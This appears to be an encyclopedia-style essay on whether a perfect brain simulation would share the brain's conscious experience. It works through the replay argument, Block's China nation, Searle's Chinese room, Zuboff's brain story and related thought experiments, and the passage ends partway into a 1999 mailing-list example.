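# Whether a perfect simulation of a brain would have the brain's conscious experience

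## The question and the replay argument

A brain simulation is a computer process whose states represent the states of a brain and change as that brain's states would. Since the 1960s, philosophers have argued about whether a perfect simulation would have the brain's conscious experience or would only compute a description of the brain, as a weather program computes a description of a storm without producing rain.

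Many philosophers and scientists expect a perfect simulation of a brain to have the brain's experience, because they think experience depends on how a brain processes information, not on what the brain is made of. One objection starts from the fact that a program run twice from the same state with the same input goes through exactly the same steps both times. If the first run came with an experience, it seems that the second must too. But a good enough recording of the first run would include everything that happens in the second, and it is odd to think that a recording has experiences.

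### Experience, computation and implementation

Conscious experience means what it is like for a subject to see, feel or think something. Philosophers call its felt qualities, such as the sting of a cut or the look of green, qualia. *Computation and Consciousness* (Maudlin, 1989) counts tickles and pains as experiences, but also pondering the fact that ice is made of water. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theories of consciousness, distinguishes experience from access consciousness, which a system has when it can use a piece of information to reason, report or act. An exact brain simulation would have access consciousness almost by definition, since it would answer questions about what is in front of it just as the brain would, but it is an open question whether it would feel anything.

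*Does neural computation feel like something?*, by the neuroscientists Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025), describes computation as a process in which inputs trigger changes of state according to a set of rules and lead to an output. A system is deterministic when its present state and input fix its next state. If a deterministic system has finitely many states, a transition table can list the state that follows each combination of state and input. On any particular run, most rows of the table describe transitions that do not happen. These rows are counterfactuals, which describe what the system would have done if its input or state had been different.

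Implementation is the relation between a program and a physical system that actually runs it, and how one defines it matters a lot. *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers 2012, written in 1993) holds that a physical system implements a computation when the system's causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. Each component of the program's state must correspond to a separate part of the machine. For every row of the program's transition table, including rows the machine never visits, being in the matching physical state and receiving the matching input must reliably cause the machine to enter the physical state that corresponds to the result.

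In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) argue that to implement a program, a machine must match it even in states that a given run never visits. A match along a single run is not enough, since anyone could construct one afterwards from a record of the run. They also distinguish implementation from external simulation, in which an observer interprets one system's states as standing for another's. A computer simulation may do both, so calling it a simulation does not settle which organisation the computer actually has.

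Computational functionalism is the view that running the right computation is enough for conscious experience, whatever runs it. In Maudlin's exact statement of this view, if someone has had a toothache for the last five minutes, there must be a program, an input and a starting state such that anything that runs that program on that input from that state will support the same sort of toothache while it runs. The main rival is substrate dependence, the view that experience also needs a particular kind of substrate, meaning the physical material and structure in which the process takes place.

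A supervenes on B when A cannot differ without a difference in B. The dependence runs one way. In an example from Chandaria and colleagues, a laptop and a person with index cards can carry out the same sorting algorithm, so the physical facts can differ while the algorithm stays the same. But the algorithm cannot change unless some physical fact changes too.

Someone can accept that experience supervenes on the physical in this broad sense and still reject Maudlin's narrower thesis that a person's experience at a time depends entirely on brain activity at that time. Two systems engaged in exactly the same physical activity would then have the same experience, if they have any. The narrower thesis matters more for the replay argument, because two differently built machines can still do the same thing for an hour.

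### What it means to reproduce an experience

People who say that a simulation would reproduce a brain's experience may mean only that the simulation would have some experience. They may mean that it would have the same kind of experience, so that if the brain tastes coffee, the simulation tastes coffee too, and the taste is the same for both. Or they may mean that another instance of the experience would occur, in addition to the brain's own.

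Someone can believe that a simulation would have some experience without believing that it would be the same kind as the brain's. Özkural (2014), in *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?*, suggests that an accurate simulation might have an experience somewhat like a human one because it keeps the relations among the brain's states, which he calls the logical structure of experience. But the physical states would be altogether different, so at the lowest level the program might experience something else.

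The forum essay *Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness* treats this retreat as a serious concession. If a brain and a computer run the same program but have different experiences, then something besides the program, such as the hardware, must help determine the experience. That seems right, but it counts only against functionalists who say that the program fixes every detail of how things feel, not against those who say only that the right program is enough for there to be some experience.

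Experiences of the same kind can be separate instances. A toothache at 12:05 and an exactly similar one at 12:30 are two instances of one kind of experience. It is less clear whether two runs of one program produce two instances. Someone could hold that the second run has the same kind of experience as the first but adds no further experience to the world, much as a second printing of a novel does not add a novel. The replay argument is easiest to follow if each run has its own instance, but it requires only that the second run would have been enough for the experience if the first had never taken place.

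### How much detail the simulation has

A simulation is exact only relative to some level of description. The same forum essay separates two claims that people often treat as one. The "theoretical" claim is that a computer simulating the physics of a brain perfectly, down to the atoms, would cause the same conscious experience as the brain. The "practical" claim is that this would also be true of a computer that simulates the brain's dynamics at some coarser level, keeps up with real time, and is small and light enough to fit on the surface of the Earth.

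Moving to a coarser level means grouping fine-grained states and ignoring the differences within each group. Physicists do this when they describe a gas by its temperature and pressure rather than by the position of every molecule. A simulation of neurons does the same when it uses one state to represent two brain states that differ only in, say, the positions of a few molecules inside a cell.

Chandaria and colleagues compare simulating a hurricane with simulating a desk calculator. A simulated hurricane leaves out the water and moving air that make up a hurricane, but a simulated calculator that shows 4 when someone types 2 + 2 has actually added the numbers. They conclude that a simulation preserves a phenomenon when the phenomenon depends only on the level of the system that the simulation reproduces. The hurricane example therefore cannot settle whether a simulated brain would be conscious,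 because people disagree about which level consciousness depends on.

An atom-level simulation of a brain also reproduces the brain's pattern of neural firing, so anyone who thinks that pattern is enough for conscious experience has reason to think the simulation would have the brain's experience. But someone can consistently believe that an atom-level simulation would have this experience while doubting that a neuron-level simulation would.

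Some opponents hold that a simulation of a brain would not be conscious, however detailed it was. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, consider a computer that simulates the biophysics of synapses, axons and neurons in the relevant part of a human brain. They grant that a functionalist would call this computer conscious even more readily than a machine that only matched human behaviour. But they argue that it would not be conscious, just as a computer simulation of a giant star does not bend space-time around the computer.

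The replay argument works at any level at which the simulation is deterministic. *Re: Qualia and the Galactic Loony Bin*, a message to the Extropians mailing list, notes that determinism is a more plausible assumption for a simulation than for a real brain, which has random noise.

### Three cells

A very small machine shows what the argument needs. It has three cells, A, B and C, each of which is either on (1) or off (0), and it receives one input, also on or off, at each step. Its rules are:

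- A(t+1) = input(t)
- B(t+1) = A(t)
- C(t+1) = A(t) AND B(t)

A copies the input, B copies A's state from one step earlier, and C comes on when A and B were both on. C therefore detects two "on" inputs in a row, after a short delay. Nobody supposes that three cells feel anything. They stand in for the billions of components a brain simulation would have.

Three digits give the state of A, B and C, in that order, starting from 000. The table shows the states for two different inputs, alongside a stored list copied down during the run on 1,1,0,0.

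| Step | Cells, input 1,1,0,0 | Cells, input 1,0,0,0 | Stored list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 000 | 000 | 000 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 110 | 010 | 110 |
| 3 | 011 | 000 | 011 |
| 4 | 000 | 000 | 000 |

Every time the cells run on the input 1,1,0,0, they go through the same five states in the same order. A device that steps through a stored list of those states shows the same sequence. This is replay, because the recording determines what comes next, not the rules for the cells. If the input changes to 1,0,0,0, the cells go to 010 at step 2, but the device still goes to 110 because that is the next entry in its list. The two agree again at step 4 by coincidence.

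With eight possible states and two possible inputs, the transition table has sixteen rows. The run on 1,1,0,0 uses four of them, and another eight would be used on other inputs. The last four concern the states 001 and 101, which the machine cannot reach from 000 on any input because C is never on unless B is too. By Chalmers's standard, the cells implement the program because they obey all sixteen rows, while the list matches only four.

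Kanai and Ma use a similar toy example, with two on/off variables in place of three cells, and call the device that stores one run a trace player. They compare it with a bigger device that stores the right output for every input history. For the three cells and four-step inputs, that would be a library of sixteen lists, one for each input sequence. The library gives the right output for any of these inputs, but it works differently from the cells on the inside. If the cells are in state 100, the next input is 0, and someone switches B on by hand, C comes on at the next step. In the library, changing the mark for B on one line doesn't change the next line, because no line produces the line after it.

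### The argument in steps

The following version is a reconstruction that combines into one argument several steps that writers often present separately. The forum post *Some thought experiments on digital consciousness*, for instance, starts with a simulated mind and goes straight to a "record and playback" scenario.

1. A deterministic simulation of a brain starts from a certain state and receives a fixed input, that is, an input sequence that its operators settled before the run. It passes through a certain series of states.
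2. Running this computation produces a conscious experience.
3. The operators run the simulation again from the same state with the same input. It passes through the same series of states.
4. If the computation produced an experience the first time, it does so again.
5. The operators then replay a recording of the first run. What happens in the replay matches what happened in the second run, state for state.
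6. The second run had something that the replay lacks, namely machinery that would have dealt with other inputs and other states. None of that machinery came into use.
7. So either the replay also has the experience, or machinery that is never used makes the difference between having the experience and not having it.

As it stands, the argument skips a step. When the cells run, A being on at one step causes B to be on at the next, whereas no entry in the stored list causes the next one. These causal links are active throughout the run, so a critic can say that the difference between running and replaying comes from them and not from the idle machinery.

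To press the argument, its defender has to leave the working links alone and remove only idle parts. In the three-cell example, cell C stays off throughout the run on the input 1,0,0,0. If C is replaced with a dead cell that can never come on, that run goes exactly as before, with A still driving B. Yet the altered machine no longer implements the program, because the program requires C to come on after any state in which A and B are both on. If an experience depended on implementing this program, replacing C would have eliminated the experience, even though C did nothing but stay off during the run.

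### Two awkward answers

By the definitions of Chalmers and of Kanai and Ma, a replay does not implement the brain's program. If the replay does have the experience, then the experience occurs without the computation that was supposed to produce it. A computational functionalist can consistently accept this, since the view says only that the right computation is sufficient for consciousness. But the computation would then explain little about the experience. For this reason, Maudlin insists that a computational theory must also make some nontrivial computation necessary for consciousness, as otherwise computation could not be essential to it.

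It is also hard to say which kinds of replay would be conscious. If a device that steps through stored brain states has a toothache, then perhaps a stack of pages printed with those states has one when somebody leafs through it, and it is hard to explain why the leafing should matter. The replayed subject would also be cut off from its surroundings. If it were experiencing a sunny afternoon, that experience would stay the same even if its operators shouted at it or switched off the lights.

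Suppose instead that only the real run has the experience, because of machinery that it never uses. A functionalist has a principled reason to say this, since it fits the definition of implementation very well. But then two machines could go through the same activity and give the same report, "yes, it still hurts", and one report would be true and the other false because of a component that does nothing in either case. Disconnecting the component would stop the pain, though no signal anywhere would change. Many ordinary properties depend on what would happen in other circumstances. A glass, for example, is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. But a pain seems different, because it is going on at a particular time, and it would be strange if a pain at 12:05 depended on how the machine would have handled an input that never came.

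Maudlin's supervenience thesis rules out an extreme version of this, in which an inert object with no causal connection to a system affects the system's experience. The thesis is one of three claims that he argues cannot all be true. A component that is connected but idle is not quite such an object, and a functionalist may try to argue that the difference matters.

Anyone who denies that the computation ever produced an experience doesn't have to accept either answer. Tononi and Koch deny it, as does anyone who thinks that consciousness depends on the substrate and that computers have the wrong one. They then have to say what a brain has that a perfect simulation of it lacks.

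## Simulated brains made of people and water pipes (1961–1980)

If running the right program is enough to produce experience, no matter what runs it, then a group of people with radios or a man turning taps could produce experience by running it. Between 1961 and 1980, a Soviet science fiction writer and two American philosophers imagined machines of this kind to show that something was missing from them. Only the last, Searle's water pipes, is strictly a simulation of a brain.

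### Fourteen hundred mathematicians in a stadium

In *The Game* (Dneprov, 1961), Professor Zarubin persuades 1,400 young mathematicians to spend a Sunday passing binary numbers to one another on the grass of Lenin Stadium. Each follows a simple rule. The narrator cuts every number he receives to its first four digits and passes these on. After about three hours, a bored student leaves.

The next day Zarubin tells them they had acted as the switches and memory cells of a Ural, a Soviet computer, and had translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The Georgian delegation had stored the program, the Ukrainians the grammar and the Russians the dictionary. Nobody there knew Portuguese. The translation was right except for the last word, which came out as "ekkedt" instead of "effort" because someone had left early or broken the rules.

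Dneprov keeps the program the same but replaces the electronic parts with people. Unlike electronic parts, people can say what they were thinking about, and none of them was thinking about Portuguese. Zarubin concludes that machines cannot think and that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking.

A delegate called Golovin objects that no single neuron has thoughts either, and that many neurons produce a thought together. Zarubin replies that in that case the air over the stadium must have been full of "machine superthoughts" that nobody there knew about, and Golovin sits down. Golovin gives up too easily, because if a whole could not think unless its parts did, brains could not think. The crowd also translated the sentence, although nobody in it could have done so alone, so a whole can have an ability that all its parts lack.

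### A billion people with radios

In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), the philosopher Block used a similar case against the view that mental states are functional states. In its simplest form, this view identifies each mental state with a state in a machine table, a transition table that also gives each step's output. Block imagines a body like yours with a hollow head full of little men. Lights in the head show input from the sense organs, buttons send signals to the muscles, and a card on a bulletin board shows the current state. Each man handles one entry in the table. For example, one man waits until the card reads G and light 17 comes on, then presses button 191 and changes the card to M.

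Block then replaces the little men with the people of China, whom he puts at a billion, and has them simulate you for an hour. Two-way radios link them to one another and to an artificial body, and satellites display the current state where everyone can see it.

Later accounts usually have each person imitate one neuron instead of looking after one row of the transition table. The three-cell machine described earlier would need three people to play its cells but sixteen to look after the rows, and most of the sixteen would do nothing during a four-step run.

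A table for a whole mind would also need far more than a billion people. Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, reports that the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland put the number at no fewer than 10^30,000,000. A system with a hundred million on/off parts has about that many possible states. Nobody can picture such a crowd, so it is hard to trust an intuition about it. This is a good objection to the figure of a billion, but Block says his argument needs only a system that is possible in principle.

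Block keeps the whole table fixed, including the entries that nobody uses during the hour, because he counts what a system would have done in other circumstances as part of its organisation. A functionalist therefore cannot dismiss the nation as merely replaying a recording of you.

Intuitively, there is nothing it is like to be this system. Block claims only that there is a prima facie doubt that it has qualia, and therefore a doubt that qualia are functional states. One objection is that the nation would be too slow. Block answers that we might meet intelligent creatures whose conversations we could follow only with time-lapse photography. Another objection is that you would still be conscious if X-rays showed that trained fleas were running the table in your head. Block answers that this assumes what he doubts, and compares it to asking someone who doubts that there is a God what he would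 say if he turned out to be God.

He agrees that a lump of grey tissue seems no more likely to have experiences than a crowd of little men. But we know that we have brains and experiences, and we know nothing comparable about the nation. Its screams are not much evidence of pain, because its designers built it to scream when you would. This seems right, but it is a reason to be unsure whether the nation feels anything, rather than to think that it feels nothing.

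Block also describes a case in which he thinks having people inside would not affect experience. Tiny people fly spaceships that behave exactly like electrons and protons, and you eat and breathe matter made of these ships until most of your body consists of them. Block thinks you would still feel pain, since your synapses would work as before. He suggests that we doubt that the nation has experiences partly because its inner workings differ so much from our psychology and neurophysiology. If so, a simulation that followed every neuron would give less reason for doubt than the nation does, although its neurons would be states of a computer rather than living cells.

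### Searle's room and the systems reply

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked alone in a room with Chinese writing and a set of English rules for answering it in Chinese. The rules amount to a program, and by following them he gives answers as good as a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He concludes that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding.

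Searle's paper is mainly about intentionality rather than experience. Intentionality is the feature of a mental state that makes it about something, as a belief may be about hamburgers. Searle says in passing that the same is true of pain, and he later applied the argument to consciousness directly. For a simulated toothache, the corresponding point would be that the man following the rules has no toothache.

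The systems reply is that the whole system understands Chinese, and the man is only one part of it, along with the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything, do the calculations in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle concludes that the system doesn't understand it either, because it is just a part of him.

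The computer scientist John McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, calls the man Mr. Hyde and the process he carries out in his head Dr. Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but McCarthy thinks Jekyll does if the process meets certain other conditions for understanding.

McCarthy has found a real gap in Searle's argument. Searle argues that a part of the man cannot understand because the whole man does not, which reverses Zarubin's argument that the whole could not think because its parts did not. But a part can do what the whole does not. For example, a person's heart contracts, but the whole person does not.

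Still, this shows only that the process might understand Chinese. Searle objects that his opponents' only reason to say that it does is that it gives the right answers, but the dispute is about whether right answers are enough. He adds that a stomach can also be described as processing information, so the systems reply would imply that stomachs understand things too. This is less convincing, because functionalists think only the right program is enough and can say that stomachs run the wrong one.

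### Water pipes for synapses

Some of Searle's critics at Berkeley and MIT proposed a program that simulates the neuron firings at the synapses of a Chinese speaker's brain while she reads stories and answers questions about them. They argued that if this machine doesn't understand Chinese, neither does the speaker. Searle called this the brain simulator reply and found it odd coming from people in artificial intelligence, because he thought their whole idea was that one can explain the mind without knowing how the brain works.

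Searle answers by giving the man an elaborate set of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. When Chinese symbols arrive, the man looks up in an English rulebook which valves to open and close. After all the right "firings", the Chinese answers come out at the far end of the pipes.

The man and the pipes reproduce the brain's pattern of firings, but nothing else about it. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and that it is absurd to suppose they do together. He adds that the man could learn the layout of the pipes, do all the firings in his imagination, and still not understand Chinese. Searle concludes that the simulation copies "the wrong things about the brain", because it has the formal structure of the firings but not the brain's power to cause mental states.

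Searle's argument is weaker when the pipes are imagined than when they are real. By Chalmers's standard, the man runs the program only if a separate part of his brain corresponds to each valve he pictures, and it is far from obvious that this is so. If it isn't, his failure to understand Chinese isn't evidence about systems that do run the program. With the real pipes, Searle does little more than claim that the idea is absurd. Many people will agree with him, but Golovin's point about neurons applies here too.

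Searle accepts that something other than neurons might produce a mind, as in Martians with a different chemistry. In a 1990 letter to The New York Review of Books, he denied holding that a computer would lack consciousness because it was made of transistors. He thinks that certain neurobiological processes, still largely unknown, cause consciousness, and that anything else that causes it must have the relevant causal powers. But he cannot say what these powers are, so he cannot check whether the pipes have them. He infers that the pipes lack them because he is already sure that the pipes don't understand.

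### Fires, rainstorms and digestion

Searle also argued that simulating a process doesn't reproduce its physical effects, an argument that doesn't depend on what it would be like to be the man in the machine. Nobody expects a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood, a simulated rainstorm to leave us drenched, or simulated lactation to produce milk. In later years he used digestion as his example. A computer might simulate the digestion of a pizza down to the last molecule, but it still couldn't digest a real pizza.

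In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle says that a computer could simulate a brain in the same sense that it could simulate the weather or the New York stock market. But he objects to confusing a simulation of something with an instance of it. A simulation of digestion has states that stand for the states of a stomach, but it doesn't break down food.

Some simulations, however, are also instances of what they simulate. Chandaria and colleagues point out that a simulated calculator really adds, and Searle himself grants that his desk adding machine has "calculating capacities". If a program simulates a chess player and someone makes its moves on a board, the program has really played chess. Chess requires only that the players make moves within the rules, whatever the players are made of, whereas digestion is a chemical change in food and can't happen without food.

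Anyone who uses the pizza example to argue that a simulated brain has no experience must first show that experience is like digestion and not like chess. Searle assumes this, while a functionalist who relies on the calculator example assumes the opposite.

Searle replies that a machine that adds prints a 4 but does not understand that "4" means four, and that the marks are numbers only because people use them as numbers. (He later argued that whether anything is a computation depends on an observer's interpretation.) A pain, however, hurts whether or not anyone interprets it. If simulations could reproduce only things that depend on an interpreter, Searle would have a good reason to think that they do not reproduce pain.

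A simulation can reproduce at least some properties that don't depend on an interpreter. Suppose a program simulates a pilot keeping a plane level, and engineers connect it to a real plane's controls. The plane stays level even if everyone on board is asleep. This doesn't show that a simulation can also reproduce conscious experience.

Kanai and Ma add that simulated water may make a simulated body float and may dissolve simulated salt, even though the computer stays dry. This helps answer one careless use of the rainstorm example, since we shouldn't expect to feel a simulated brain's pain any more than we feel other people's. It doesn't settle whether that pain would be real. Most people accept that simulated salt dissolves only in the simulation, but even if a pain occurs only in the simulation, there is still a fact about whether anyone feels it.

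### What a simulation would need in order to count

In June 2026 Kanai and Ma tried to specify when a simulation would also be an instance of what it simulates. They agree with Searle's side that neither a static description of a brain nor a film of one is conscious, and that a lookup table with arbitrary labels doesn't become conscious just because an observer matches its entries to a mind. But they object that critics generalise from these cases to every physical system that people call a simulation.

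Kanai and Ma's view, intrinsic computational functionalism, is that if consciousness is a matter of computation, it depends on the computation a system carries out because of its own physical organisation, regardless of how anyone interprets its states. Searle contrasts simulation with duplication, and Kanai and Ma add a possibility between the two, which they call intrinsic realisation. A machine intrinsically realises a program if it implements the program and the states that match the program's states are real divisions in the machine that affect what it does next. Unlike a duplicate, it need not be made of the same material as the brain.

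They illustrate this with two registers, x and y, each holding 0 or 1. At each step, x takes the old value of y, and y becomes 1 if exactly one of the old x and the input was 1, and 0 otherwise. If both start at 0 and the input is a single 1 followed by zeros, a 1 passes back and forth between the registers for as long as the machine runs. If someone holds y at 0, x soon settles at 0 too. A machine with two physical registers that behave like this under every input and every such interference realises the structure, whatever the registers are made of. A table of correct outputs does not realise it, for the same reason that the library of lists differed from the three cells.

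A simulation shares a brain's organisation in this sense only if the relevant states, inputs, possible interferences and possible measurements of the two systems match one to one. Interfering with a part of one must have the same consequences as interfering with the corresponding part of the other. If the relevant organisation includes the body or surroundings, the simulation must include counterparts of these too.

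Block's nation, as he described it, would probably fail this test at the level of neurons. Its current state is a single symbol on a satellite display, so nothing in the nation corresponds to keeping one neuron silent while leaving the rest alone. A nation with one person per neuron could do better. Kanai and Ma say that many bizarre systems lack the brain's internal structure or its density of events in time, but that if one of them met every condition of the correct theory of consciousness, its strangeness would no longer be an argument against its being conscious.

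Searle's water pipes are harder to exclude because each synapse has a matching connection. Shutting one off could have the same effect on the rest of the system as blocking the synapse would, provided the man's rulebook covers what to do next. Kanai and Ma don't discuss the pipes, but they say something similar about the Chinese room. They say the room fails if it only shuffles symbols and lacks the right organisation, but if the whole room has the same organisation as a system that understands, Searle has to say what else is missing.

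They do argue that the states must be the machine's own, because otherwise a clever enough observer could match the states of a rock to those of a mind. They also admit that their conditions allow a system to have several intrinsic organisations at different scales, and they leave open which of these matters for consciousness.

Kanai and Ma's theorem states that if consciousness depends on such an organisation, and a simulation has the same organisation as a brain, then the simulation has the same conscious properties. They acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from the definitions, and they do not argue that consciousness does depend on such an organisation. They want critics to name the structure that a simulation lacks and explain why consciousness needs it. That is a reasonable thing to ask of Searle, but he could just as reasonably ask them why organisation should be enough.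 Someone who is sure that the pipes feel nothing can accept the theorem and still deny that consciousness depends on organisation.

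## Playing experience back from a recording (1981–1999)

Block and Searle replaced the brain's cells with people or pipes and kept the program running. In *The Story of a Brain* (1981), the philosopher Zuboff instead used real neurons that fired just as they would in a living person, but removed, one at a time, the things that normally make them a single brain.

### A brain cut in two

A disease is destroying all of a rich young man's body except his nervous system. His scientist friends move his brain to a bath of nutrients and attach a machine that can cause any pattern of neural firing. They study paid subjects to learn which patterns go with pleasant situations, then produce those patterns in him. He might, for example, experience looking through a hole in the ice at the fish in a frozen pond.

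The friends all accept "the neural theory of experience", Zuboff's name for the view that whether someone has an experience, and what it is like, depends on the pattern of activity in his nervous system. On this view, a pond and a body are normally needed to produce the pattern for experiencing a pond, but not if the machine can produce it without them. Most people who expect a simulated brain to be conscious would agree so far.

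A drunken watchman falls against the bath, and his arm splits the brain into its two hemispheres. Healing would take two months, so a scientist called Bert proposes joining the severed neurons with tiny wires. Only Cassander objects, suggesting that the hemispheres may have to be next to each other for the whole brain to have an experience. The others ask how the hemispheres would know that they were connected by wires.

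Cassander's worry about distance seems weak. Blackmon (2010), in *Minds and Material Composition*, points out that according to physics an ordinary brain is already a scattered object, like anything else made of molecules. The wires would only lengthen some of the gaps, and each hemisphere would still affect the other.

The friends give up on the wires because impulses would take slightly too long to cross and would spoil the timing. Radio has the same problem. Bert then suggests fitting each hemisphere with a cartridge that plays a recording of the impulses it would have received from the other hemisphere. Since no impulses have to cross, none arrive late, even if the hemispheres are in laboratories on opposite sides of town.

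Cassander says that this abandons actual causal connection, which is a good reason for a reader to stop following the argument here. In the three-cell machine, cell A sends B the signals 0, 1, 1, 0 when the input is 1, 1, 0, 0. Suppose someone cuts the connection and plays B those four signals from a tape. B goes through the same states as before. But if someone now switches A off by hand at step 1, B still comes on at step 2, whereas with the connection in place it would have stayed off.

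Someone who stops here can deny that the two hemispheres together have the single experience the whole brain would have had, without saying that the young man feels nothing. Each hemisphere is still half of a living brain, with neurons that make one another fire, and it may have an experience of its own. This position doesn't depend on treating idle machinery as important, because the impulses between the hemispheres helped make neurons fire in the undivided brain and no longer do.

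(One might suspect that the trouble started earlier, since a machine that forced every neuron to fire would have made the brain's connections useless from the beginning. But the friends worry about impulses that can no longer cross the gap, so the neurons must still have been affecting one another.)

The friends reply that the neural activity is the same wherever its impulses come from, and that if they attached a mouth, it would report the young man's pleasure. But suppose the left hemisphere controls the mouth and someone destroys the right one. The left hemisphere, fed by its cartridge, would go on describing the fish just as before, so its report can't show that the two hemispheres are having an experience together.

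### One neuron per bath

Since the hemispheres no longer affect each other, the friends see no reason to run them at the same time. One laboratory can play its half of an experience today and the other its half tomorrow. The friends also stop caring whether the hemispheres face each other.

Ten centuries later, billions of people want to take part. The reasoning that allowed dividing the brain into two pieces also allows four, and the divisions continue until every neuron has its own bath, cartridge and attendant. No neuron makes any other neuron fire. *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2022) later approached this arrangement with laboratory techniques.

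The attendants still fire the neurons in the right order and at the right times. Zuboff notes that this is inconsistent, because their predecessors had decided that timing between the hemispheres didn't matter. He suggests they brought timing back because programming the impulses would otherwise have involved no art.

An attendant called Spoilar has just replaced a worn neuron with a new one of the same type. Everyone does this, and it seems harmless because living cells constantly replace their own matter. A neighbour whose bath has broken is about to miss an experience due in five minutes, and asks to take Spoilar's place at a firing later in the day. Spoilar realises that, by the same reasoning, neither of them has to miss anything. His neuron is the same type as his neighbour's, and everyone agrees that a neuron's position doesn't matter, so he can fire it where it is, once for his neighbour's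 experience and once for his own. Zuboff later argued that identical brains share a single experience.

But then one neuron of each type, firing repeatedly, would be enough for all the experiences. And since a neuron can't detect that it is repeating itself, or whether it fires before or after another neuron, each type would need to fire only once. Neurons in any ordinary head already do that, so the baths would be unnecessary.

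A second attendant, also called Spoilar, reaches the same conclusion in a different way. He wires his neuron into a chain of others and realizes that a single firing can be part of both the chain and a programmed experience. After vandals kill many of the neurons in the baths, he looks at the heads of the people inspecting the damage. Each head contains billions of neurons of every type, with perhaps millions of each type firing at any moment. If the neurons' connections and positions don't matter, every firing required for the day's experience is already happening in any one of those heads.

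This undermines the friends' original theory. They believed in neurons because of observations, and observations are experiences. If a few stray firings are enough for any experience, then having those observations is no reason to believe that brains are anything like what physiology describes. Zuboff's second Spoilar concludes that physiology "reduces to absurdity" unless Cassander was at least partly right.

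The friends' mistake is in the question "How would it know?". Each time they ask it, they assume that a change which makes no difference inside any one part makes no difference to the experience. But according to the neural theory, experience depends on a pattern, which is a relation among many firings, and no single neuron registers the pattern it belongs to. Once the parts are single neurons, the friends' assumption implies that the pattern doesn't matter either, which contradicts the neural theory.

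So one can keep the neural theory and reject the assumption, but this leaves open which relations matter. Someone who thinks order and timing are enough can accept that the scattered neurons have an experience and reject only Spoilar's last steps, while someone who thinks the neurons must affect one another has to reject the argument earlier, at Bert's cartridges.

Hofstadter and Dennett published *The Story of a Brain* in *The Mind's I* (1981) with their own comments. They ask whether the same argument would prove that we don't need books, since a printer could just print the alphabet once. They also borrow a joke from the logician Raymond Smullyan, who proposed learning the piano one note at a time, with a month on middle C and separate days for the rests. They conclude that how things are organised in time and space matters. That is enough to reject the single firing, but it doesn't settle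 whether introducing the cartridges was already a mistake.

Hofstadter and Dennett also complain that Zuboff makes the cartridges sound too simple. In their analogy, strikes close every television station, and a company offers viewers cartridges that produce ten channels of realistic news and soap operas. Somebody would have to make all those programmes, and they think only the real world contains enough information to do it. This is a good objection to inventing a lifetime of new experiences, but a much weaker one to replay, because a recording of a real run already contains the detail.

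### Einstein's brain as a book

In Hofstadter's dialogue "A Conversation with Einstein's Brain", from the same anthology, Achilles and the Tortoise discuss a book with a page for each of Einstein's neurons. Each page lists numbers describing the neuron, including how much stimulation it needs to fire, which other neurons it affects, and how its connections change with use. To ask Einstein a question, someone converts the sounds into firings of the neurons for hearing, uses the pages to calculate which neurons fire as a result, and reconstructs Einstein's spoken answer from the firings that would have moved his mouth.

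Hofstadter replaces cells with paper and makes everything extremely slow. But unlike a recording of what Einstein said, the book holds a starting state and what a reader needs to work out the next one, so a new question gets a new answer. The causal links between neurons also remain, though indirectly, because what the reader finds on one neuron's page affects what he writes on another's.

The question is whether the book together with someone working through it would be conscious, not the book alone. This is much the same question as the one about Searle's man and his water pipes. A case of replay would need a second book that lists every neural firing from one finished conversation. A reader could turn its pages in order and speak Einstein's half of the conversation, but he would not be working anything out, and he could not use the book to answer a new question.

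### Moments computed out of order

Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) changes the order as well. Paul Durham makes a simulated copy of himself and experiments on it. The copy counts to ten while machines in different places compute its successive states in a scrambled order. The counting seems normal to the copy.

He couldn't have noticed anything else. The state in which he says "seven" includes a memory of having just said "six", whichever of the two the computer worked out first. Zuboff's mouth example has the same weakness. The copy's report is part of the sequence, and the sequence is the same by design, so we can't use his report to tell whether the order of computation matters.

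It is also unclear how anyone could compute the moments in the wrong order, since each state is normally computed from the one before. One way is to find a shortcut, and the three-cell machine has one. On the input 1,1,0,0, its state at step 3 must be 011, because the third input is off, the second is on, and the first two are both on. Someone can therefore work out step 3 without working out step 2, but then the state at step 2 does nothing to produce the state at step 3.

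There is no obvious shortcut of this kind for a brain. The alternative is to run the simulation once in the normal order, save every state, and then recompute each moment in any order from the saved state before it. Each step is then a real calculation, but it starts from a recording and not from the previous step of the same run. Either way, scrambling the order also breaks the causal links between moments, so the reader who stopped at Bert's cartridges can stop here for the same reason. (The computer did run everything in the normal order once, and if the copy had an experience then, his memory of it would be no different.)

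Durham draws the conclusion that Zuboff's attendants found intolerable, that moments of experience will join up wherever they occur, even among unrelated events scattered like dust through the universe. He then runs a simulated world briefly and lets it stop, expecting its inhabitants to carry on without a computer. Zuboff and Egan follow nearly the same argument, which doesn't itself determine whether its conclusion is a discovery or proof of a mistake along the way. But if Zuboff is right that the conclusion destroys our reasons for believing in brains, it also destroys Durham's reasons for believing in computers, and therefore in his own experiment.

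### The 1999 exchange

In June 1999, members of the Extropians mailing list argued about a replay in which every part of the brain goes on working. Hal Finney set it out in *Re*, the message on the "galactic loony bin" mentioned earlier. He was arguing against computational theories of consciousness, and used a line of code to show what he had in mind:

x = u × v + y × z

A brain simulation would contain many such lines. If u is 2, v is 3, y is 1 and z is 4, then x is 10. On the first run, the program calculates each value and saves a copy. On a second run from the same state with the same input, it calculates each value again, checks it against the saved copy, and continues with the new value. Finney then changes the program so that it still does the calculation and the check, but continues with the saved 10 instead of the 10 it has just calculated.

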